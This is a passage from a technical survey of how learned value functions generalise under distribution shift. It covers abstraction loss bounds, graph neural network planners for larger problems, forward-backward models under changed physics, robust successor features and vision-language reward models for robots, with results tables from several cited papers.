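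This merging puts positions at very different distances from the goal into the same abstract state, so no single value is correct for all of them. The abstraction preserves which action is best, so it is enough for ranking actions, but it loses the distance to the goal that accurate bootstrapped targets need.

### The bound without abstraction

Since a single observation doesn't reveal the position, the theory treats the whole history of actions and observations as the state. There are infinitely many histories, and training can include only a finite number of them. Suppose the agent acts almost optimally after histories it has observed and arbitrarily after all others. Mustakim and Lehnert prove that

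loss ≤ [(1 − u) ε (R_max + γV_max/2) + u V_max] / (1 − γ).

The loss is how far the agent's expected discounted reward falls short of the best policy's. u is the share of discounted visits that go to unknown histories, and ε bounds the error in the agent's action probabilities after known histories. R_max is the largest reward for one step, and V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value.

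With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and no error on known histories, V_max is 10 and the bound is 100u. If 1% of visits go to unknown histories, the loss is at most 1. At 10% or more, the bound is at least 10, the largest possible loss, so it provides no information. With γ = 0.99, the bound becomes uninformative at 1%.

Keeping u small is hard because once an agent enters an unknown history, every later history in the episode is unknown too. The agent can't have observed a long history without also observing its beginning. If it enters an unknown history after m steps of a long episode, u is 0.9^m, so it has to stay within known histories for 22 steps before the bound drops below 10.

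### The bound with abstraction

An abstraction assigns each history to one of a finite number of abstract states. The agent learns the rewards and transitions between these states in training, then follows the policy that is best in that abstract model. The main theorem limits its loss on the test task:

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [A_r + (γ/2)V_max A_p + E_r + (γ/2)V_max E_p].

A_r and A_p, the approximation errors, measure how much the rewards and transitions after individual histories differ from those of the abstract states that contain them. E_r and E_p, the estimation errors, measure how much the abstract rewards and transitions differ between the training task and the test task. The sum adds the errors averaged over the optimal policy's visits in the test task to those averaged over the learned policy's visits.

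Requiring a small average error, weighted by visits, allows an abstraction to merge many more states than requiring a small error in every state. Suppose a corridor of 20 cells leads left to a reward, and the agent always goes left. An abstraction with only two states, "at the reward" and "elsewhere", gives the agent a 1/20 chance of moving from "elsewhere" to the reward at each step. The absolute differences between the abstract and true transition probabilities add up to 0.1 in 19 of the cells and 1.9 in the cell next to the reward. If all cells count equally, the average error is 0.19, and it shrinks as the corridor gets longer. Mustakim and Lehnert call an abstraction with small average errors a successor-weighted model reduction, because the errors are weighted by expected discounted visits, as in the successor representation.

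The weights depend on the policy. If the agent always walked away from the reward, merging the whole corridor into one state would produce no error, but the result would be useless. The theorem avoids this by also including the optimal policy's visits. But both sets of visits come from the test task, so a designer can't calculate the bound from training data alone.

The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.9 and exact rewards, it equals 90 times the total transition error, if that error is the same under both policies. An error of 0.11, with about 6% of the probability in the wrong place, raises the bound to about 10. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying sources of failure than for predicting scores.

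### Too few or too many abstract states

Merging more histories into each abstract state tends to raise the approximation error, because the state then contains situations that require different actions. Splitting the histories into more abstract states makes it more likely that the agent will encounter one during the test task that it never saw in training.

Mustakim and Lehnert quantify the second effect by drawing the training and test visits from random distributions over n abstract states. After T training observations, the expected share of test visits to unseen abstract states is

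(n − 1)/(T + n − 1).

With 1,000 observations, this share is 0.7% for 8 abstract states, 9% for 100 and 50% for 1,000. The calculation treats the observations as independent, but a real agent's successive steps are closely related.

The formula for approximation error is less well supported. In the paper's final result, the error falls at a different rate than in the lemma used to derive that result, and the lemma's bound on transition error hardly changes as the number of abstract states grows. The paper's experiment is better evidence for the trade-off.

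In that experiment, the agent remembered only its last few actions and observations in the warm-cold lattice. For each possible memory, Mustakim and Lehnert tabulated how often each action was optimal across the training positions, and the agent chose actions in those proportions. If a memory was missing from the table, the agent acted at random. When it started 50 steps from the goal, it made the fewest mistakes with a memory of four steps.

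A memory of one or two steps contained too little information about the direction of the goal. With more than four steps, the agent made more mistakes because more memories were missing from the table. A direct walk from three steps away produces three warm signals and ends, while one from 50 steps away can produce ten in a row, which may never have happened in the training walks. The agent made more mistakes in total as the starting distance increased, but not more in proportion to the distance.

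The experiment didn't use the eight-direction abstraction. With four actions and two observations, a four-step memory can take up to 8⁴ = 4,096 forms, though some are impossible. The researchers built the table by enumerating cases and used the true positions to find the optimal actions, rather than having the table learned by trial and error.

Training also has to include every abstract state that matters. In a simpler example, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the agent should go left or right, and later cells show nothing. An agent that remembers only the sign reaches the goal from any distance if it saw both signs in training. If it trained on only one, it fails when it meets the other. An agent that uses its whole history soon acts at random, because its table has no entries for longer histories.

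Mustakim and Lehnert don't offer a tested method for learning such an abstraction, leaving that to future research. They also suggest that generalising to more complex tasks requires a small, finite set of abstract states. An upper bound on loss can't establish this, because it gives conditions under which an agent does well without showing that other kinds of agents do badly.

### Value functions for any number of objects

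A different kind of evidence comes from classical planning, where a problem lists objects, facts about them such as "block A is on block B", and actions with known effects. The value V(s) is usually the number of actions still needed to reach the goal, so a greedy policy moves to the state with the lowest V.

Some of these value functions apply to problems of any size. Suppose the goal is to uncover a particular block and end with an empty gripper. The exact cost is

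V = 2n + H,

where n is the number of blocks above the target and H is 1 if the gripper is holding a block. With three blocks on top, V is 6. Picking one up lowers it to 5, and putting it down lowers it to 4. The same formula works for 50 blocks, although n has no upper limit, so generalising to larger problems doesn't always require a finite set of abstract states.

In *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021) trained graph neural networks to learn such functions from optimal plans for small problems. Each object is a node, and objects mentioned in the same true fact exchange messages. After 30 rounds, the network adds up the results to compute V for any number of objects. This is another example of algorithmic alignment, and the choice of operation mattered again. Networks that combined messages with a smooth maximum solved all 306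 larger test problems, 300 of them with the fewest possible actions, while those that used a sum instead left 36 unsolved.

The six longer-than-optimal plans were all in Rovers, where several vehicles each have their own map. Ståhlberg and colleagues had predicted trouble there, because the exact value depends on relations among three objects, which this type of network can't represent. They tested this explanation with robot vacuum cleaners. When the robots shared a map, the network solved all 20 problems optimally, but when each robot had its own map, it solved one.

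In VisitAll, where a robot has to reach a cell on a grid, the network's values did not track the true distance closely on larger problems. A linear formula that recovered the distance from these values had an error of 0.06 on training problems and 1.91 on larger ones. The robot still took a shortest route every time, so the values kept the right order even though their scale changed.

Most of these tasks were simplified to a single goal, such as delivering one package. With many goals, finding the shortest plan can be very hard even when a simple strategy works, such as putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, therefore trained V only so that its greedy policy solved the training problems, without requiring optimal plans. They report that methods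 aiming for exact optimal values generalised less well in such domains.

### Ranking actions the planner did not take

Choosing an action with V requires evaluating every state that the next action could lead to, and the number of these states grows with the problem, whereas Q needs only the current state. Müller, Oster and colleagues found in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) that networks computing V took 4 to 18 times as long, on average, as those computing Q. But Q trained in the ordinary way usually generalised worse than V.

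The reason was unseen actions again. The training plans contained only the actions that an optimal planner had chosen. The networks estimated the cost of those actions to within about 0.5 to 2.2 steps on average, but gave the alternatives almost the same cost, so the choice among them was close to random. Müller and colleagues added a penalty for each action a that the planner didn't take:

max{0, V*(s) + 1 − Q(s, a)},

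where V*(s) is the cost of the best plan. If the goal is 6 steps away, the penalty applies whenever the network gives an alternative a cost below 7. Like conservative Q-learning, this makes actions missing from the data look worse. Some alternatives may in fact be equally good, but the planner's choice is still optimal.

The table gives the largest number of objects each policy reached before its success rate fell below 30%, for one of the three network designs tested. The tests stopped at 100 objects.

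| Domain | Training sizes | V | Plain Q | Q with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 52 | 5 | 54 |
| Floortile | 7–18 | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Logistics | 6–40 | 47 | 50 | 100 |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Transport | 6–38 | 72 | 46 | 100 |

On harder competition problems, the penalty raised the average success rate from 27% for V to 58%. LAMA-first, a conventional planner, averaged 55%. V and Q were trained on the same plans, so this is good evidence that information about rejected actions helps with larger problems.

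Müller and colleagues trained their networks only on small problems, but they chose among the trained networks by running them on new problems of increasing size, so larger problems did influence the result before the final test. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced this procedure in an earlier paper, also called *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, and found that it improved scaling in all nine domains they used.

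### Learned transitions and the zero on Logistics

In *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could handle larger problems without a value function. Their models predict an encoding of the next state on the way to the goal. The agent then lists every state it can legally reach in one action and moves to the one whose encoding is closest to the prediction. Its moves are therefore always legal, though they may lead away from the goal.

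The study compared a relational encoding, which counts patterns of facts around each object and ignores the objects' names, with one that gives every object a fixed slot in a list. The table shows success rates on larger problems, in per cent, for the best model with each encoding and for the best version of a transformer that predicts actions directly.

| Domain | Training size | Test size | Relational | Fixed slots | Transformer |
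|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–7 blocks | 9–17 blocks | 50 | 0 | 13 |
| Gripper | 2–8 balls | 12–42 balls | 42 | 0 | 79 |
| VisitAll | 1–16 cells | 24–121 cells | 100 | 16 | 64 |
| Logistics | 1–5 goals | 7–15 goals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another passage in the paper implies 25% instead of 42% for Gripper. With either figure, the relational encoding helped in three domains, and every learned model scored zero on Logistics, where trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. The best relational model had solved 85% of new Logistics problems with two or four goals, so it had learned something about the domain that did not carry over to larger problems.

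Gupta and colleagues blame the long chains of dependence between trucks, planes and packages, which one-step predictions don't capture. The encoding may also have contributed, though they didn't test this. It counts only patterns that occurred in training, so it leaves out any new pattern that arises when a location has more packages than before. On a grid, by contrast, a cell has at most four neighbours however large the grid is. In Mustakim and Lehnert's terms, larger Logistics problems would then lead to abstract states that training never visited.

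These problems were also hard for conventional search. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved only 26% of them when set to find optimal plans within 60 seconds.

The Q-functions that reached 100 objects show that some learned networks can handle Logistics. But Müller and colleagues trained on problems with up to 40 objects and generated up to 100 problems of each size, while Gupta and colleagues had 12 training problems in total. The test problems also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from learning values instead of transitions.

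## Changed physics: when the same action has a different effect

A large Logistics problem follows the same rules as a small one, since a truck moves the same way however many packages there are. When the physics changes, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state, so values learned from the old transitions may be wrong, and conservative penalties don't correct this.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* that training one forward-backward (FB) representation on data from many kinds of physics works badly if nothing in the input shows which environment the agent is in.

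### One model for two layouts

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a column of five cells beside a wall. The wall has doors at the top and bottom cells, and going through either one earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In layout A only the top door is open, and in layout B only the bottom one. The right first move is up in A and down in B, but the agent observes only its position, which is the same in both.

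If half of the recordings come from each layout, pushing at the top door succeeds half the time. A model that can't distinguish the layouts treats the top door as one that opens at random on each push. With a discount of 0.9, the value of standing at that door satisfies V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.91. The same holds at the bottom door. From the middle, both first moves are worth 0.9² × 0.91 ≈ 0.74, so the model ranks them equally.

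If the agent goes up in layout B, it finds the door closed. The estimate for pushing again is still 0.91, while walking to the other door is worth only 0.9⁴ × 0.91 ≈ 0.60. The agent therefore pushes at the closed door forever. Bobrin and colleagues found similar behaviour in grids with randomly placed walls, where FB's values did not account for the walls and its policy directed the agent into them.

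The averaging affects FB's policies for every task vector z. In a grid with doors in random positions, Bobrin and colleagues fixed a state, sampled many task vectors and checked which action FB's policy chose there for each one. When they trained FB on a single layout, the action was the same for most vectors, probably because most goals lay beyond the same open door. When they trained it on several layouts together, the action varied between vectors. They call this interference because the same task vectors have to encode policies for conflicting futures.

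The paper also proves that FB's loss is at most 3R/(1 − γ) × (ε + Δ), where R is the largest reward, ε is the worst error that the best possible FB model makes on any of the training environments, and Δ is the error from limited data and imperfect training. Adding environments can't lower ε, but the extra data can lower Δ. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that mixing environments lowers performance, as the paper acknowledges. The paper states the theorem for unseen environments, but the proof bounds the error only for the training environments.

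### Inferring the dynamics and grouping the policies

The first repair, Belief-FB, gives the model the missing information. A transformer takes a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and summarises them in a vector h. A second network learns to predict the next state from h, a state and an action. In the example, a single failed push at the top door identifies layout B, so h should record it. The transformer ignores the order of the transitions and never receives rewards, which makes h more likely to describe the environment than the task.

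FB training then uses h as an extra input to the forward network:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, [h; z])·B(s′) ρ(s′).

The model can now predict different futures for the same position and action. Bobrin and colleagues also tried using h as an input to B, but this blurred the values and lowered performance.

In a new environment, the agent first receives one recording of random exploration, from which the transformer computes h. The method is zero-shot in the sense that no weights change, but it needs some experience of the new physics. That experience also has to be informative. For example, if the agent never touches a door during exploration, h can't contain information about which door is open. In the grid and maze tests, performance was poor when the recording was shorter than one training episode, and making it longer than one episode didn't improve performance further.

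Rotation-FB adds a second fix by changing how training chooses task vectors. Plain FB draws many of them uniformly from the surface of a sphere. Rotation-FB draws them from a region centred on h, so environments with different dynamics use different parts of the sphere. A parameter κ sets how tightly the vectors cluster. If κ is too low, the regions overlap and the policies interfere again, but if it is too high, each environment gets too narrow a range of policies.

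In theory, the error then depends on the largest number of environments in any one region, rather than the total number. But the proof assumes that each region has separate parameters in both F and B, while the actual method shares its networks across regions. The theorem is therefore a better explanation of the idea than of the scores.

### Scores on new layouts, winds and floors

Two of the four test environments, Four-Rooms and PointMass, each used 20 new layouts drawn by the same procedure as the training layouts. In Four-Rooms, an agent on an 11 × 11 grid has to reach other rooms through doors whose positions change. In PointMass, a moving point has to cross a random maze.

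In the other two environments, the test conditions were outside the training range. In AntWind, a four-legged robot has to walk forward in a wind. Training covered 16 wind directions from three quarters of the circle, and the test used four from the remaining quarter. In OGBench's Scene environment, friction was between 0.4 and 1.0 in training and between 0.1 and 0.3 in the test.

The table gives the score on training dynamics, then on unseen dynamics. AntWind's scores are total rewards, and the others run from 0 to 1. Contextual-FB is an earlier method that adjusts the reward according to how likely each transition is under the new dynamics. "FB with labels" receives the identity of each training environment as an input.

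| Method | Four-Rooms | PointMass | AntWind | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| Laplacian features | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 340 / 290 | 0.30 / 0.10 |
| HILP | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 | 0.50 / 0.30 |
| Contextual-FB | 0.35 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 450 / 350 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| FB with labels | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
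| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

The row for FB with labels is the best evidence for interference. The method scored at least 0.9 on the training versions of Four-Rooms, PointMass and Scene, so the network could represent all those environments once labels told them apart. It failed on unseen dynamics because it had not been trained on the new environments' labels. The vector h can still be useful for unseen dynamics, since similar dynamics tend to give similar vectors. In AntWind, the vectors formed a circle that matched the wind directions, including the four left out of training.

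Bobrin and colleagues claim up to twice the zero-shot return of the baselines. On unseen dynamics, Rotation-FB scored 3.1 times as high as the best rival in Four-Rooms and 2.2 times as high in PointMass. Outside the training range, the advantage was smaller, at 1.6 times in AntWind and 1.4 times in Scene. Belief-FB's lead over Contextual-FB in Scene, 0.45 against 0.40, is within the variation between runs. Unlike Belief-FB, however, Contextual-FB requires training new classifiers for each new environment.

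Testing outside the training range was not always harder. Rotation-FB kept 86% of its training score in AntWind but only 72% in Four-Rooms. One reason may be that the quarter of wind directions left out of training has training directions on both sides. The wind's forward and sideways components each stay within their training ranges, and only their combination is new. The friction test is a clearer case of extrapolation, because every test value was below every training value.

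These are small tests. AntWind has four unseen winds and a single task, walking forward, so it doesn't show that the model can handle new tasks and new physics together. The physics also stayed the same throughout each episode, so the tests don't cover cases like a robot that picks up a heavy box halfway through a job and has to notice the change and replace its h.

### When averaging does little harm

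Plain FB sometimes copes with changed physics. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) trained models on three simulated bodies whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times the usual values. When tested at the usual values, which lie between those two, plain FB matched a model trained directly on the test physics for two of the three bodies. At twice the usual values, it did worse than that model on all three.

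Averaging may explain both results. The average of a body with half the usual mass and one with 1.5 times the usual mass is close to an ordinary body, and a similar gait may suit all three, but the average of two mazes resembles neither. Interference should therefore matter most when different environments require different actions.

Jeen and colleagues also gave F, B and the policy a memory of the last 32 steps. This version did at least as well as the other methods in every setting, with its largest gains at twice the usual values. For two bodies, it slightly beat the model trained on the test physics. That comparison is doubtful because the exploring agent covered fewer states with the heavier bodies, so the model trained on its recordings had poorer data. Adding the last four observations and actions to the input instead usually made FB worse.

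The memory was a GRU, a small recurrent network that updates its summary at every step. On a different test, where observations randomly disappeared, replacing the GRU with a transformer lowered the score, and training collapsed when both F and B used transformers. This is consistent with Belief-FB's success, because Bobrin and colleagues trained its transformer separately to predict next states and gave the output only to F.

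Memory also helped bring FB to a real robot. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation while varying friction, the masses of body parts and other physical properties. The policy received its recent observations and actions, so it could adjust to the physics. F and B also received details of the simulated body that a real robot can't measure, which is possible because only the policy has to run on the robot. In a different simulator, the model's average reward fell only from 222 to 207. On the real robot, it followed recorded motions, reached poses and pursued new rewards without retraining. The simulator test measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how accurate the value estimates were under the new physics.

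### Making the physics an input

Successor features have the same weakness as FB, because Barreto and colleagues assumed that only the reward changes between tasks. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this assumption by treating successor features from an old environment as noisy measurements of those in a new one.

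Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, instead describe the physics with a list of weights p, just as successor features describe the reward with weights w. The probability of each transition has to be a weighted sum of known features, with p as the weights. On a slippery floor where the agent moves as intended 80% of the time, for example, the transitions are a mixture of 0.8 "moves as intended" and 0.2 "slips sideways", so p could be (0.8, 0.2). The value is then

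Q(s, a) = pᵀ T(s, a, z, q) w,

where T is a learned matrix, z describes the reward for which the policy is best, and q describes the physics for which it is best. If p = q, the formula is exact for a perfectly learned T. Otherwise it applies the new physics p only to the first step and assumes the old physics q from then on.

The resulting error can be large. Nikulski and colleagues bound it by γκ/(1 − γ)² times the largest possible one-step reward, where κ limits how much the transition probabilities differ in total. If the chance of moving as intended changes from 0.80 to 0.75, the probabilities change by 0.1 in total, so κ is at least 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then at least 9 times the largest one-step reward, while no value can exceed 10 times that reward.

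Using a collection of old policies makes this problem worse, because an overestimated value for a policy learned under very different physics can determine which action is chosen. The bound is therefore tight only if all the policies, not just one, come from similar physics.

### Larger value errors, better decisions

Nikulski and colleagues tested the method on a three-by-four grid with one blocked cell. One exit gives a reward of 1, another gives −1, and every step carries a small penalty. The agent sometimes slips sideways, so a long route away from the bad exit can be better than a short one beside it.

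The full method and a baseline, Borsa and colleagues' universal successor features, were both trained on the same four settings, which combined a 65% or 95% chance of moving as intended with a penalty of 0.02 or 0.2 per step. Two restricted versions were each trained on two settings, one varying only the penalty and the other only the chance of moving as intended. The test covered 620 combinations of chances from 65% to 95% and penalties from 0.01 to 0.2. Nearly all of them lie between the training values, so this is a test of interpolation.

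Value error is the average absolute error in Q, and policy accuracy is the share of states in which the agent picks the best action.

| Method | What varied in training | Value error | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | charge and slipping | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | charge and slipping | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Restricted version | charge only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
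| Restricted version | slipping only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The baseline shows the averaging problem again. It was trained on floors where the agent moved as intended 65% or 95% of the time, but it had no input describing the physics. Its errors were lowest when the chance of moving as intended was slightly below 80%, the average of the two.

The full method was best on both measures, but the other three methods come in the opposite order on accuracy from their order on value error. The version that trained only on slipping had the worst value error and the second-best policy accuracy. (The difference between 86.7% and 86.8% is too small to matter.)

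This can happen because, as in best-of-N selection, only the ranking of the actions matters. For example, if one action leads to the good exit in 4 steps and another in 6, with no slipping or discounting, a penalty of 0.2 per step makes them worth 0.2 and −0.2. A model that uses a penalty of 0.1 gives them values of 0.6 and 0.4. Its average error is 0.5, but it still ranks the shorter route first. On a slippery floor, a short route past the bad exit might be worth 0.45 and a safe detour 0.50. A model that underestimates the slipping might give them values of 0.55 and 0.52. Its average error is only 0.06, but it ranks the wrong route first.

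The choice of test settings may also have favoured the version that trained only on slipping. According to Nikulski and colleagues, charges above about 0.2 per step make it best to head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one. A model that misjudges the charge would make more mistakes at those higher charges, but the test stopped at 0.2. The grid is also so small that the accuracy gap between the best and worst methods is less than one cell per setting. Policy accuracy counts every wrong action equally, whether it barely lowers the agent's return or sends the agent into the bad exit.

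In all these tests, the agent received the true values of w and p, so it didn't have to work out how slippery the floor was, which is the problem that Belief-FB's transformer addresses. In a separate test, Nikulski and colleagues made the agent estimate w and p from its own experience and measured its rewards over the first 50 steps. The full method adapted quickly in every new setting, while the baseline and a version that handled only changes in physics did so in some. The agent still received the features that p and w multiply, which it would have to learn on a real robot.

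## New scenes and robot bodies: judging progress from images

Moving a robot arm to another kitchen may leave the effects of its actions unchanged while changing almost every pixel of its camera image. A value function that takes images as input must then estimate how far a task has progressed in a scene that its training data doesn't contain. Using a different arm causes a similar problem because the arm also appears in the image.

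Videos of robots rarely come with rewards, so researchers often use progress as the value, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at its completion. In an expert's video of T frames, frame t gets the label

V(o_t, g) = t/T,

where o_t is the image and g is an instruction such as "fold the cloth". The label assumes that experts make steady progress. It also depends on the length of the video, so an image ten frames before the end is worth 0.8 in a video of 50 frames and 0.9 in a video of 100. Progress is therefore only a rough guide to temporal distance.

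### Shuffled frames and value order correlation

In *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2025) estimated task progress without any training on robots. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Given a whole video and the instruction, the model estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each frame.

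When the frames were in their original order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers for every video, regardless of how well the robot did. GVL shuffles the frames so that the model has to judge each one by its content. It still identifies the first frame, because many videos would look just as plausible in reverse.

To measure the results, Ma and colleagues introduced value order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames. If no two estimates are equal,

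VOC = 1 − 6 Σ d_t² / [T(T² − 1)],

where d_t is the difference between a frame's position in the video and the rank of its estimate. VOC is 1 if the estimates rise throughout and −1 if they fall throughout.

Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf in a five-frame video, and the progress estimates for the frames are 0.10, 0.30, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.90. Their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The ranks of the second and third frames each differ by one from their positions in the video, so VOC is 1 − 6 × 2/120 = 0.9.

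In another video, the robot drops the cup after the third frame. Accurate estimates might be 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, with ranks 1, 4, 5, 2 and 3. The squared differences add up to 16, so VOC is only 0.2. A model that returned 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 regardless of the images would score 1 on both videos.

VOC is high for any estimate that rises with time, so researchers mostly compute it on expert videos, where progress should rise. Even there, a high score doesn't show that the estimator would detect a failure. VOC also doesn't measure the size of the estimates, so the score stays the same if they shrink towards a constant in an unfamiliar scene but keep their order. And it compares only frames of the same video, whereas a critic has to compare the outcomes of different actions.

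Ma and colleagues tested GVL on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of its scores were well above zero. GVL shuffles the frames, so these scores can't come from counting frames. LIV, an earlier value model, ordered the frames no better than chance when the goal was given in words.

### Updating weights during a video

Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, took a different approach, in which a small part of the value function keeps learning while it is in use. VITA starts with CLIP, a pair of frozen networks that turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. It joins the list for the current frame to the list for the instruction, which gives z_t. A small adaptation network f, with weights θ, then takes one gradient step for each frame:

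θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η ∇‖f(P₁z_t; θ_{t−1}) − P₂z_t‖².

P₁ and P₂ are learned matrices that produce two compressed versions of z_t, and f has to predict one from the other. This needs no progress label, because both versions come from the frame itself. After the step, the progress estimate is

V(z_t) = h(f(P₃z_t; θ_t)),

where P₃ is a third learned matrix and h is a small network that stays fixed during use. The updated weights carry over to the next frame, so they also act as a memory of the video so far.

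Predicting one compressed version from another has no obvious connection to progress, so training uses meta-learning to create one. It runs the same updates on videos with known progress, measures the error of the resulting estimates, and adjusts the matrices and starting weights to reduce that error. The updates therefore improve progress estimates on the training videos, but they are not guaranteed to do so in a new scene.

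VITA is "zero-shot" in that it gets no examples or labels from the new task, but its weights do change. On validation videos, VOC fell from 0.78 to 0.30 when the step size η was increased from 0.1 to 1. Ziakas and Russo warn that updating a value function at every step could be unsafe on a working robot.

VITA was trained on 2,986 expert demonstrations of one type of robot arm picking up and placing objects in four versions of a toy kitchen. The table gives its VOC on new videos. The fine-tuned model is a small network trained on CLIP's output for single frames, so it can't use earlier frames. The recurrent model replaces VITA's adaptation network with a GRU, whose weights stay fixed during use.

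| What changed | Task and place | Fine-tuned | GVL | Recurrent | VITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick and place, toy kitchen | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Scene | Pick and place, laundry machine | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Scene | Fold cloth, dark wooden table | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Scene | Fold cloth, folding table | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Scene | Fold cloth, robot desk | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
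| Scene | Sweep, tray | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Body | Pick and place, toy kitchen | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Body | Stack blocks, toy kitchen | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Both | Stack blocks, folding table | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Both | Pick and place, drawer at robot desk | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Folding, sweeping and stacking were absent from training, so in most rows the task is new too. The laundry machine is the cleanest test of a new scene, and VITA's score fell there from 0.78 to 0.72. For a new robot body, the cleanest test is picking and placing in the toy kitchen with a different arm, where the score rose to 0.82.

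VITA beat the recurrent model on five of the nine changed datasets. It lost on two of the folding sets and on both pick-and-place sets with the new arm. The recurrent model's average over the nine was slightly higher, at 0.683 compared with 0.679 for VITA. Changing the weights during use therefore had no clear advantage over ordinary recurrent memory in this test.

VITA's memory of earlier frames made a large difference to its scores. When Ziakas and Russo reset its weights before every frame, VITA could still adapt to the current frame, but its scores fell to between −0.02 and 0.21.

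A model with memory can also count frames. VITA and the recurrent model receive them in order, while GVL receives them shuffled, so the comparison probably makes the two models with memory look better than they are. But Ziakas and Russo point out that shuffling removes information a value function may need. A half-folded shirt looks much the same whether the robot is folding or unfolding it. Their GVL results also come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

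One test of whether VITA tracks more than elapsed time used recordings from a heavily randomised controller, whose progress is less steady than an expert's. A model that tracked only elapsed time would have the same VOC on these recordings as on expert ones. VITA's average VOC was lower than on expert recordings for all five sets, as was GVL's. The recurrent model's was lower for four.

This result depended on the choice of training examples. VITA trained on the eight most varied short segments of each video. A version trained on all segments passed only one or two of the five tests (the paper's table marks two passes, but its average corresponds to one). A pass also requires only a difference in the averages, however small. And the recordings came from the same kitchen and robot arm as the training data, so the test doesn't measure whether VITA can recognise poor attempts in a new scene.

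VITA's estimates also served as rewards for training new policies on ten simulated tasks. These policies scored 0.815, compared with 0.779 for policies trained on the simulator's detailed reward, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Every reward in the comparison led to a score of at least 0.746, perhaps because all the recordings came from expert controllers, which makes good behaviour fairly easy to learn even from a poor reward.

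### Failed attempts and unfamiliar robots

When a value function supplies rewards, mistaking failure for success can be worse than ordering frames poorly. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts succeed, and a model marks 30 as successes, including 18 of the real ones. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 60%, because 12 of the 30 rewards go to failures. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) makes this case for precision and tests reward models on about 10,000 labelled attempts in each of four sets of simulated tasks.

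Several groups have trained general-purpose reward models, which take a video and an instruction and are meant to work for any robot. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings of real robots with labels that people had verified. Its own model, RoboReward 8B, was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. The leading general-purpose models still had large gaps in accuracy, which varied between robot bodies and scenes. Models that were more accurate on the recordings also produced better policies when they supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, in simulation and on real robots.

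*Robometer* (2026) tested the same kind of model on 976 recordings from three academic institutions, none of which had been in the training data of any model compared. The recordings cover six bodies, including human hands, and three of the bodies were also new to Robometer. In one failed attempt shown in the paper, RoboReward's estimate of progress stayed high. Measuring VOC on expert videos would miss this kind of error, though a single example doesn't establish how often it happens.

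Robometer's training addresses the problem more directly. Besides predicting progress for each frame, the model learns to identify the better of two recordings. A model that only counts frames would do badly at this, because a failed attempt can last as long as a successful one.

The wording of the goal may also cause errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give the same recording, with the same scene and robot, contradictory rewards when the instruction is paraphrased.

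### Mapping a new appearance to familiar states

Lighting and backgrounds can also change while the task and the robot stay the same. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes in TD-MPC2, a method that plans with a learned model of the world. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers z, called a latent state. A dynamics model d predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a Q-network helps score the predicted trajectory.

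A new background moves z away from the states in the training data. The dynamics model then bases each prediction on the previous faulty one, so the error can grow before the Q-network receives the result.

VIGOR tries to keep the latent states the same when only the appearance changes. During training, it shifts every image by a few pixels and blends half of them with unrelated photographs. It then adds two losses. The dynamics loss is

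‖d(z_t, a_t) − z′_{t+1}‖²,

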